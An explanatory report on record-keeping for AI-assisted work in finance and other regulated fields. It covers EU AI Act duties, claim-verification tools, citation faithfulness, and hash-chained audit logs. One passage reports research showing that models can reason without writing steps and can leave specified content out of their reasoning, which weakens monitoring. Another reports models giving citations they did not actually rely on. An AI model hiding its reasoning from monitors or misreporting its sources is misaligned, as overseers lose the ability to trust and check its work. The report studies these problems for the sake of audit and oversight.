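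Advisers recommend doing more than the text of the law requires. IAPP looks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the triggers for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It says an organisation chart isn't evidence of oversight. The law firm DLA Piper advises deployers to record and analyse overrides, where a person rejects the system's output, and to use the patterns to improve the system. The bank could use override records to find the problem with bonuses, but these records, like the review records under FINRA's supervision rule, would show little about the results that staff accepted.

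### When the duties begin

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The general date had been 2 August 2026. The EU said it postponed the articles because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

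Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its mortgage system to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without Article 12 logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

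How much this matters for language models depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies often replace the model inside a product, and a new model could alter how the mortgage system reads every payslip. A regulator would have good grounds to call that significant. A provider might answer that the intended use, the screens and the scoring formula had not changed. If that argument succeeds, the exemption could continue for years after the 16-month delay ends.

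The European Commission may also narrow the logging duties for AI in products before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 12, for those products.

### Publishing AI text without a label

Article 50(4) already applies. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The deployer does not have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

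The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require that review to be done by people with relevant knowledge, who must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the accuracy of the facts. Correcting the grammar, giving cursory approval or having another AI system review the text doesn't count. The guidelines aren't binding, but they go further than FINRA's rule on approving advertisements, which requires a name and a date but doesn't specify that anyone check the facts.

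Most of the text that staff write with assistants is outside the article's scope. The guidelines exclude internal documents, so the memo about the smaller broker and the deviation report would need neither a review nor a label. They also exclude a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations, and most advertisements and product descriptions. A fund's fact sheet might count as a product description, though claims about sustainability could bring it back into scope. The article does cover investor information on a listed company's website. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose AI system writes market commentary on investment issues of public interest. If nobody reviews the substance before publication, the firm has to label the commentary.

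Neither the article nor the guidelines' section on human review requires a record of the fact-checking. But a firm that publishes without a label has a strong incentive to keep evidence, because it may have to show the authorities that it qualified for the exception, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, the exception no longer applies if an employee has an assistant rewrite part of the commentary after the editor has approved it. A careful firm would therefore record which version the editor approved and whether AI changed the text afterwards.

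The presence or absence of the label is weak evidence about accuracy. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code for firms that use or supply generative AI, explains that the disclosure informs people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Without a label, readers can't tell whether a person wrote the commentary, a person reviewed what AI wrote, or the firm broke the rule.

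### What the code asks firms to document

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Signatories get a predictable way to show that they comply, while other firms may face more requests for information.

The code's provisions on human review are mainly about policies. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having appropriate policies for review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies may rely on their existing procedures and professional standards.

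An inspector could learn from such a policy how the firm meant to review its market commentary. But under the guidelines, "the mere existence of an editorial policy" is not enough for the exception. Even a signatory would therefore be wise to keep an entry for each text, recording the version, the reviewer, the date and the facts the reviewer checked. Since the guidelines already require at least fact-checking, the entry would add only a few minutes to the review.

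The code also covers the provider's separate duty, under Article 50(2), to mark AI output so that software can detect it. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. One method is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words, but text of fewer than 200 tokens (very roughly 150 words) is often too short to watermark reliably. If an analyst copied one figure from an assistant into a paragraph of their own, there would be almost no watermark to detect. The code defines "provenance information" as a record of where a piece of content came from, how and when a system generated or altered it, and what processing followed. This record covers a text as a whole rather than each claim in it.

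### The unfinished logging standards

Article 12 doesn't specify most of a log's contents, so engineers will look to technical standards. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and then listed in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the bank's software company could defend its log by pointing to the standard.

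Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now gives ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 date but still lists the European version of that standard as a final draft. The planned date for that version is 14 June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. If that date holds, providers of credit-scoring systems will have less than six months to adapt their logs before Article 12 applies to them.

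StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as setting requirements for logging "events in AI systems" and including an information model, which is a common structure for the entries. A common structure would let a bank with five AI suppliers search all their logs in the same way, and an inspector wouldn't have to learn five formats.

Because the standard focuses on events inside the system, it will probably be less useful for recording checks. If the loan officer clicks "accept" in the mortgage software, the software can log the click with a name and a time. But it has no event to log if the officer opens the payslips in a separate program and finds the bonus there. The supplier could add a field where officers enter what they compared, but Article 12 does not clearly require one.

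### South Korea's documentation duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's comparable duties. Its duties cover "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loans and job applicants. Article 34 requires businesses that supply such systems, or use them to offer services, to arrange human supervision and to prepare and keep documents that let others confirm what safety and reliability measures the businesses took.

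This duty requires a business to document how it manages its system, but doesn't expressly require an entry for each result. A Korean bank with the same mortgage software would need to document how its staff supervise the scoring. It could do so by describing the procedure and naming the people responsible, without recording anything about this applicant's payslips.

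## Can software split an answer into claims and tie each to its source?

None of these laws requires a firm to record a check of every claim in an assistant's text, and few firms could afford to check them all by hand. Software can do part of the work by dividing an answer into claims, searching for passages that bear on each one, and marking the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The best tools for checking figures in company accounts rarely accept a wrong number. But "supported" means only that a passage backs the claim, and the passage may be wrong or describe something else.

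### One answer, step by step

The method became popular after 2023, when Min and colleagues published FActScore, which breaks a long text into short facts and counts how many a trusted source supports. Most later tools follow similar steps. Suppose the assistant tells the analyst: "The broker reported net capital of $410,000 in its unaudited December filing. It must hold at least $250,000, so it has $160,000 to spare."

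| Step | Result for this answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | Reported net capital of $410,000 in December; must hold at least $250,000; has $160,000 to spare | The word "unaudited" has disappeared |
| Make each claim understandable alone | "It" becomes the broker's name, and the minimum gets the name of the rule | The software picks the wrong company or rule |
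| Find candidate passages | A page of the filing and a paragraph of the rule | The search misses the page or returns an old version |
| Run a support check | A comparison of each claim with its passages | A matching number belongs to another year |
| Label the claim | Supported, contradicted or unsupported | "Unsupported" can mean an invention or a failed search |

The support check estimates whether the claim must be true if the passage is true. Some tools use a small model trained on thousands of labelled examples, and others use a general language model to judge the claim against the passage. If the filing shows net capital of $410,000, the first claim is supported, and if it shows $140,000, the claim is contradicted. If the search returns only the filing's cover page, the software marks the claim as unsupported even though the right page exists.

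*CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for financial questions, warns that an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative if a checker gives one verdict on the whole answer. Incomplete splitting has the same effect. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that software sometimes treated a statement with several parts as one claim and accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts.

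The labels also need to be distinct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace the work of AI agents, lists five conditions that current systems often conflate: an answer has a citation, the source is relevant, the source supports the claim, the source contradicts it, or the answer leaves out evidence. A link beside the $250,000 shows only that the figure has a citation.

### How splitting changes the meaning

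Losing the word "unaudited" matters because the filing still supports the shortened claim, so a supervisor would see the label "supported" next to a figure that no auditor had examined. Nothing would show that the assistant's original sentence had included a warning.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a tool they built at Microsoft to reduce such losses. A language model first discards sentences with nothing to verify and trims opinions from the rest. It then looks for ambiguity, such as an "it" that could refer to either of two companies, and resolves it only if readers would probably agree on the meaning. Finally, it writes the claims, usually with square brackets around anything it inferred from context.

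Researchers tested Claimify, a tool that extracts claims from text, on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Of the extracted claims, 99.0% followed from the original sentence and its context, compared with 89.1% for the weakest of three other tools. Claimify also captured 87.6% of the verifiable details. To check whether the claims kept enough context, the researchers searched for evidence on each claim as written and again with all its context restored. In about a fifth of cases, the two versions got different verdicts or the evidence for the shorter claim didn't support the full one. In one of their examples, a sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of President Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect", it might be marked as supported because a search finds a Miller who designs buildings.

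The same researchers built both the tool and the test behind these results, and GPT-4o did the splitting and most of the grading. The researchers checked samples of about 80 items by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. It is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

Claimify missed 12.4% of verifiable details, which is the most worrying figure for record-keeping. Missed details don't appear in the record even as unchecked claims, so the record looks complete. Claimify also drops a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity, even when part of the sentence is clear. If it couldn't determine whether "It" meant the smaller broker or the analyst's own firm, it would leave both the $250,000 and the $160,000 off the list of claims. A firm should therefore keep a list of the sentences the software skipped.

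There is also no obvious point at which to stop splitting an answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield the claim that California exists. In their test, two rival tools extracted 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same set of answers. A vendor's statement that sources support 95% of an assistant's claims therefore means little unless the vendor also specifies how it counted the claims.

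One remedy is to split less aggressively. *TriQua* (2026) extracts a basic fact with its qualifiers attached, so "unaudited" and "December" would stay with the $410,000. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved accuracy considerably when each part had its own evidence and a reliable label. When the software had evidence only for the whole claim, or the labels were unreliable, splitting helped less and could even make the verdicts worse.

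### When a passage fits and the claim is still wrong

A checker may label a correct subtraction unsupported because the result, $160,000, appears in neither the filing nor the rule. *TRACER* (2026), a method for tracing the work of AI agents, records which tool result supports each sentence and whether the sentence is a quotation, a compression or an inference. A reviewer who saw "inference" beside the $160,000 would know to check the reasoning as well as the two figures.

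The reasoning might fail even if both figures are right. For many brokers $250,000 is only the minimum, and the requirement rises with the size of their business. If this broker's requirement was $380,000, it would have $30,000 to spare, even though the rule's text supports the claim that it must hold at least $250,000. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for a passage that supports a claim when read alone, but not once its context or a missing condition is taken into account. The paper's improvements to checking don't solve this problem. The stability study in the deviation report is another undercutter, because its figures match the claim but it covers an older formulation.

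Sources can also be wrong. If the broker overstated its capital, the software would correctly report that the filing supports the $410,000 figure, but the firm would still be relying on a false number. Wording the claim as "the filing reports net capital of $410,000" helps because that statement is true either way and makes clear to the supervisor that the figure itself remains unchecked.

Arithmetic is the easiest of these problems to fix, because ordinary software can do the sums. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models' accuracy fell from 95.6% on simple lookups in financial documents to almost zero on calculations with several variables. Current models are much better at mathematics, but a firm doesn't need to rely on that.

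### How often an assistant's citations support its claims

Many assistants already add links to their answers, and a firm could skip the separate check if those links reliably supported the text. At the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Cited but Not Verified*. Fourteen language models, including leading ones from early 2026, researched 130 questions on the web and wrote reports with citations. Software then matched each cited sentence with its link and opened the page. A language model judged whether the page was on topic and supported the facts in the sentence.

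For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A supervisor who clicked on a few links and saw pages on the right subject would think the claims were far better supported than they were.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

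The test may be too harsh because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the citation may have been for only some of them. A claim also failed if the cited page didn't mention it, so many of the failures may be true statements with the wrong link.

Other tests give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions, models and standards of support, so a brokerage can't use these figures to judge how its own assistant performs on capital rules. It would have to test the assistant on the firm's own documents.

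### Checks built for accounts and medical text

Figures in company accounts are well suited to automatic checking because American public companies attach machine-readable tags to them. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to recompute an assistant's answer. A language model interprets the question and proposes which figures and formula are needed. Other software then takes the figures from the tagged filing and the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, but never from the answer being tested. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the software would add $34.55 billion for research to $27.60 billion for sales and administration and compare the assistant's answer with the total, $62.15 billion. If the software can't establish a figure or formula, it gives no verdict.

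Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations. They also compared it with a language model acting as judge. Of Qwen3-30B's answers to 600 questions, the judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones, while VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and 304 right ones. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, got nearly all of those 600 questions right, so there were few wrong answers for either checker to catch. On GPT-5.5's answers to the other two sets, the judge accepted 9 and 31 wrong answers.

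On a set of 403 questions answered by GPT-5.5, VeriFin accepted 282 correct answers but rejected 28 other correct ones and gave no verdict on 80 answers. In one case it had compared a correct figure for 2025 with the accounts for 2026. On the smallest set, all 34 of the GPT-5.5 answers it accepted were correct. This is weak evidence that VeriFin makes no errors, because the true error rate could still be as high as 10%, and 19 of the 59 entries in its list of financial measures were specific to that set. VeriFin's method also depends on structured data. A drug factory could check the 9.4 °C figure against the sensor log in much the same way, but it couldn't check the sentence about stability by calculation.

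*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) covers a wider range of statements. Its software sorts claims into six types, including dates, comparisons, regulatory references and calculations, and checks each type differently. In 1,200 answers that financial experts had annotated, it flagged 90.2% of the claims that the evidence contradicted or didn't support, and 92.7% of its flags were correct.

FinGround was weakest on small numerical errors, which a human reader would probably miss too. It caught only 71.4% of wrong figures that were within 5% of the right one, such as $400,000 instead of $410,000. Hedged wording such as "approximately" caused 52% of the false alarms, and figures that a company had later restated caused another 31%. FinGround can also rewrite the claims it rejects, but this introduced a new error in 4.1% of the rewritten claims that Guo and colleagues evaluated. If software has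 rewritten a sentence, the record needs to include both versions and a new check of the rewritten one.

In a four-week trial, 24 analysts put 1,847 queries to FinGround and reported 27 errors it had missed. That is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group, and the count leaves out any errors the analysts also missed.

Medical researchers are working on the same problem. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, compare AI-written clinical text with the patient's electronic health record. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that retrieval alone leaves long medical answers hard to trace fact by fact. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, measure whether source documents support a model's judgments about possible bias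 in medical studies. They object that evaluations often test only whether a model agrees with human experts. The same objection applies in a drug factory, where an assistant might agree with the quality unit that a batch was unharmed without having any evidence.

### ProvenanceTrace

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combines these steps in a design for companies that need to show regulators how AI contributed to a decision. All three authors work at Domyn, an AI company. They describe the work as a vision paper and include preliminary tests to show that the design is feasible.

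The design has three layers. The data layer stores the material an answer might have come from, in a common format with one line per item. The material is source documents for an ordinary assistant, and for agents it also includes their reasoning steps, tool results and decisions.

The retrieval layer picks out names and keywords from the question and the answer, looks them up in an index, and ranks the resulting passages by shared words and by similarity in sentence structure and meaning.

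The verification layer splits the answer into claims, compares each with its original sentence, and then checks the claims according to the firm's policy. It compares general text by meaning, while for figures it standardises the format and compares the value, unit and scale. A specialised language model then rechecks any claims that seem unsupported. This can correct a false alarm about a true claim, but it can't catch false claims that passed the earlier checks, because the model doesn't receive them. The firm can then accept a claim, flag it for review or block it.

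Saxena and colleagues ran two tests. In one, eight specialised agents gathered market information and produced investment advice in response to 420 prompts, each run twice. In the other, a model answered 241 general questions three times each, with Wikipedia as the reference.

| Measure | Investment advice | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
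| Search found support in its top five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims labelled supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

The paper reports the remaining 12.6% and 30.4% of claims as hallucinations, but many may be true. In the Wikipedia test, the search's top five results lacked a supporting passage 27.3% of the time, which is close to the 30.4% hallucination rate. The paper partly attributes this higher rate to the difficulty of finding evidence in such a large collection.

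The 87.4% may also be too favourable because the evidence for the investment advice included the agents' own logs. If one agent misread a share price and another repeated it, the log would support the repeated figure. Such a match is useful for tracing an error, but it doesn't show that the figure is correct.

Domyn's own language model also judged whether the passages supported the claims, and nobody calibrated its judgments against human reviewers or compared the design with other tools. The software labeled claims as supported or unsupported using scores for similarity and logical support. Saxena and colleagues report that supported claims scored significantly higher on the same kinds of scores, but the labeling method makes this close to guaranteed. The share of supported claims in the financial test barely varied between runs, which shows that the checker is consistent but doesn't show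 that its judgments are correct.

ProvenanceTrace is still a useful design because it keeps each claim, its evidence and the steps that produced it in one system. The paper lists human review and comparisons with other methods as future work. Until those are done, a bank can't tell from the results how many false claims would get through.

### A supporting passage may not be where the claim came from

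Suppose the model produces the $250,000 figure from patterns in its training text, then links to a passage that happens to contain the same figure. The citation supports the claim and should pass a support check, but it is a false record of where the claim came from.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source. They found up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

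Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls. They gave a model five passages and had it answer a question with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

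The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 2.9% on a set of web questions. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers, and found no improvement. They used a small model, so the rates may not apply to commercial assistants. The test could also miss some unfaithful citations, because a model that answered from its training and then cited the best available passage would look faithful if the four planted words didn't change its citation.

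A supervisor deciding whether to rely on the $250,000 figure only needs to know that the current rule supports it. Faithfulness matters more when the firm is tracing an error. If the firm discovered that its library contained an outdated copy of the rule, it would search its records for claims that cited that copy, and would miss any claim that the model had taken from the copy but linked to another document.

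*ProvenAI* (2026) argues that an audit trail should therefore show which documents an answer was sensitive to, as well as those it cited. A firm can test this by removing a passage and running the model again. If the $250,000 disappears, the passage probably mattered. If the figure stays, it may have come from training or from another passage. The test works only if the firm has kept the prompt, all the passages and access to the same model, and testing every claim would be slow.

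Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text has the same weakness as a citation if a firm keeps it as evidence of provenance. The model can write "I compared the minimum with the current rule" without opening the rule.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record of the work a model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their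 reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things in ordinary use. The trend may continue, since *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

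If a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing any steps, it can also recall a capital requirement without mentioning where the number came from. A log of tool calls is better evidence than the model's written reasoning because it can show whether the software retrieved the rule before the model wrote the figure, although it can't show that the model used the rule.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

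Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 claims, of which 40 are false. A checker that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones will flag 32 false claims and 96 true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| True claims | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

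Only 32 of the 128 flags point to a false claim. An analyst who finds three false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss flags without checking them. The checker is still useful, because the 13% of claims it flags contain 80% of the errors.

Of the 872 claims that passed the check, 8 are false, or about 0.9%, compared with 4% of claims before the check. If errors are independent, a report with 25 passed claims still has about a 21% chance of containing at least one false claim.

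These results depend on how many claims were false before checking. If the assistant is used on an unfamiliar subject and 200 of its 1,000 claims are false, the same checker passes 760 claims, of which 40 are false. The error rate among passed claims rises from 0.9% to 5.3%, although the records still show the same label.

The average also hides differences between kinds of error. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a disproportionate number of the eight missed claims would be near misses, such as $400,000 for $410,000. Others might cite a real source that doesn't apply, such as the stability study. Running the same checker again wouldn't help much, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

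### What to record about an automatic check

An entry that contains only "verified" leaves out most of what a later reader needs. The entry should record that software did the check, along with the software's name and version. It should include the software's wording of the claim next to the original sentence, so that a reader can see that the software dropped "unaudited". It should also include the source passage, or an exact reference to a version the firm has kept, because a web page or a rule may change.

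The result should show whether the passage contradicts the claim, the passage merely fails to support it, or the search found nothing. The method also matters, because an inspector should give more weight to a recomputed total than to a language model's assessment that a paragraph supports a sentence. For an inference such as the $160,000, the entry should point to the claims behind it and note whether anyone has checked that they justify the conclusion.

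The firm should also keep the checker's measured error rates, with the date of the test and the kind of text tested. Entries can omit these details if the checker's version number leads to them. An entry for the net capital figure that includes the error rate might read: "The filing reports $410,000. Checker version 3.2 compared this claim with page 4 of the December filing and found it supported. The filing is unaudited. The March test used 1,000 similar claims, 40 of them false, and this version passed 8 of the false ones."

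## How can the record be made complete and hard to alter?

An entry like the one for the $410,000 is weak evidence if someone could have written or changed it after a dispute began. It also describes only one step. To reconstruct how a figure got from an assistant into a signed contract, an inspector needs entries for every step. Software can capture most of these steps, and cryptography can expose later changes to the entries. But protecting the record doesn't correct entries that were false from the start or supply ones that nobody made.

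### What to capture

| Event | What to keep | What usually writes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, the user and the time | The assistant |
| Model run | The model requested, the model that answered, and the settings | The assistant |
| Retrieval | Each passage, its document's version and its fingerprint | The search software |
| Tool call | The request and the result | The assistant or the tool |
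| Answer | The exact output before anyone edits it | The assistant |
| Edit | The old and new text, the editor and the time | The document system |
| Check | The claim, evidence, method, checker, time and result | The checker or checking software |
| Sign-off | The approver, the time and the fingerprint of the approved version | The document system |
| Use | What the firm sent, signed or released, and when | The email, contract or batch-release system |

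The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that software computes from a text. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and changing one character gives a completely different result. If the firm keeps the hash of the paragraph the model received, an inspector can hash a copy of the rule and check whether the two texts are identical. The firm must keep the paragraph too, because nobody can recover the text from the hash.

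Several programs write these entries, so the entries need a shared identifier. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log entry for an email lacks this identifier and the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour. Nobody can then tell whether a person approved the email.

OpenTelemetry is a project that standardises the data software reports about its own activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the first five rows of the table. But software that follows the conventions should not capture prompts or answers by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Capturing retrieved documents and the contents of tool calls is also optional. A brokerage that kept the default settings could find out which model answered at 10:02 and how many tokens it used, but not that it wrote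 $250,000. For systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the log.

Even with every option on, the conventions require only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If someone later replaced the file behind that identifier with an amended rule, the log would point to text that the model never received. The predefined operations include chat, retrieval and tool use, but not human edits, approvals or checks, so a firm would have to add those itself. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now directs readers to a new repository. The conventions were still in development when they moved there, so the details may have changed.

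### Linking the events

To show which passage led to which sentence, a record needs more than a list of events. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model of provenance from the web's main standards body, links passages to sentences using three types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a claim. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or software.

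| PROV relation | Example from the memo |
|---|---|
| used | The drafting at 10:02 used a paragraph of the rule |
| wasGeneratedBy | The drafting produced the $250,000 claim |
| wasDerivedFrom | The claim came from the paragraph |
| wasAssociatedWith | The assistant did the drafting |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The assistant worked for the analyst |

A check is then another activity. It uses the claim and the current rule, produces a result, and has the analyst as its agent. With the memo in this form, software could list every claim that had no recorded check when the firm signed the contract.

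PROV distinguishes between using something and deriving something else from it. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, a passage can be in the prompt without affecting the answer. Software can record "used" automatically because it put the passage there, but "wasDerivedFrom" has to be inferred. A firm that recorded a derivation for every citation would record unfaithful citations as real derivations.

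### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, computes the hash of entry n roughly as follows:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ eₙ)

H is SHA-256, eₙ is the entry's content, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose entry 1 is the assistant's answer, entry 2 is a note that nobody checked the $250,000 figure, and entry 3 is the supervisor's approval. After the smaller broker fails, someone changes entry 2 to "compared with the rule". The new content doesn't match the stored h₂. If they replace h₂ too, entry 3 no longer matches h₃, and so on to the end of the log. An inspector's software can recompute the chain from the beginning and find the first mismatch.

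An administrator with full access could alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes, leaving a chain that looks valid. The only way to detect this is to compare the chain with a copy of its latest hash that the administrator can't change, so aiAuthZ lets operators save that hash elsewhere. The saved copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the most recent entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Storage that nobody can overwrite, one of the options under Rule 17a-4, prevents both kinds of tampering.

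A hash chain can allow a firm to delete sensitive text. In aiAuthZ, the hash of each entry covers a digest of that text, not the encrypted text itself, so the chain will still verify after the firm erases an old prompt that contains a client's details.

### Merkle trees

To confirm that an early entry belongs to a chain, an inspector needs all the later entries too, which may concern other clients. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes the entries, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the standard for public logs of websites' security certificates, uses two formulas:

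hash of an entry = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

hash of a pair = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. For a log with four entries, e₁ to e₄, let a, b, c and d be the hashes of the entries. The rest of the tree is:

p = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b)

q = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)

root = H(0x01 ‖ p ‖ q)

To prove that e₃, the check of the $250,000, is in the log, the firm gives the inspector e₃, d and p. The inspector computes c from e₃, then q from c and d, and finally the root from p and q. If the result matches the root the inspector already has, e₃ was in the log when the firm computed that root. The inspector doesn't see the contents of the other three entries.

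Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For 2²⁰ entries (about a million), the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A second kind of proof shows that entries have been added to a log without changing or removing earlier ones. In the IETF's example, a log grows from four entries to seven. An inspector who saved the old root needs only one more hash, which covers the three new entries, to compute the new root. If the firm had altered any of the first four entries, the result wouldn't match the firm's new root. For a log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million), this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

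### Trusted timestamps

All these proofs depend on the inspector having a root that the firm couldn't have replaced. A trusted timestamp is one way to provide it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out a protocol for this. The firm sends the root to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the entries, and one timestamp covers the whole tree.

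The timestamp is evidence that an entry existed before a particular time, but it doesn't show that the analyst did the work at the time written in the entry. If the analyst writes the entry on Wednesday and dates it Monday, a Wednesday timestamp won't reveal the backdating. The firm should get a timestamp before it relies on the claim. If it signs the contract at 15:00 on Tuesday, a timestamp from 14:00 is strong evidence that nobody added the check after signing, whereas one from midnight that night would leave nine hours in which someone could have.

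The firm could also publish the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider hash chains with unalterable storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one. They think a blockchain is mainly useful in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. A brokerage that answers to a known regulator probably doesn't need one, but it does need something outside its own control, because a log that an organisation runs for itself still requires others to trust that organisation (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

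### Two designs for audit trails

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a trail that covers a language model from its training data through its evaluation, release and later incidents. It also records human decisions as events, including approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements about matters such as licensing, each with the person responsible and the reason. The design has three layers, which capture events, store them in a hash chain, and let auditors search and verify them.

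One of their examples is a bank's chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With the trail, investigators could establish which model version, prompt template and settings were in use that day and who had approved them, but they would still have to work out why the chatbot gave bad advice.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source library in Python. Add-ons record training runs and requests to a working model, managers enter the details of an approval through a command-line tool, and everything goes into one hash-chained file. They claim "modest overhead" but report no measurements of speed or storage, and no trial in a real organisation. They also suggest that replaying the chain would reveal entries missing from the end, but a plain hash chain can't reveal this. The design allows for outside timestamps that would solve the problem, but the library doesn't include them.

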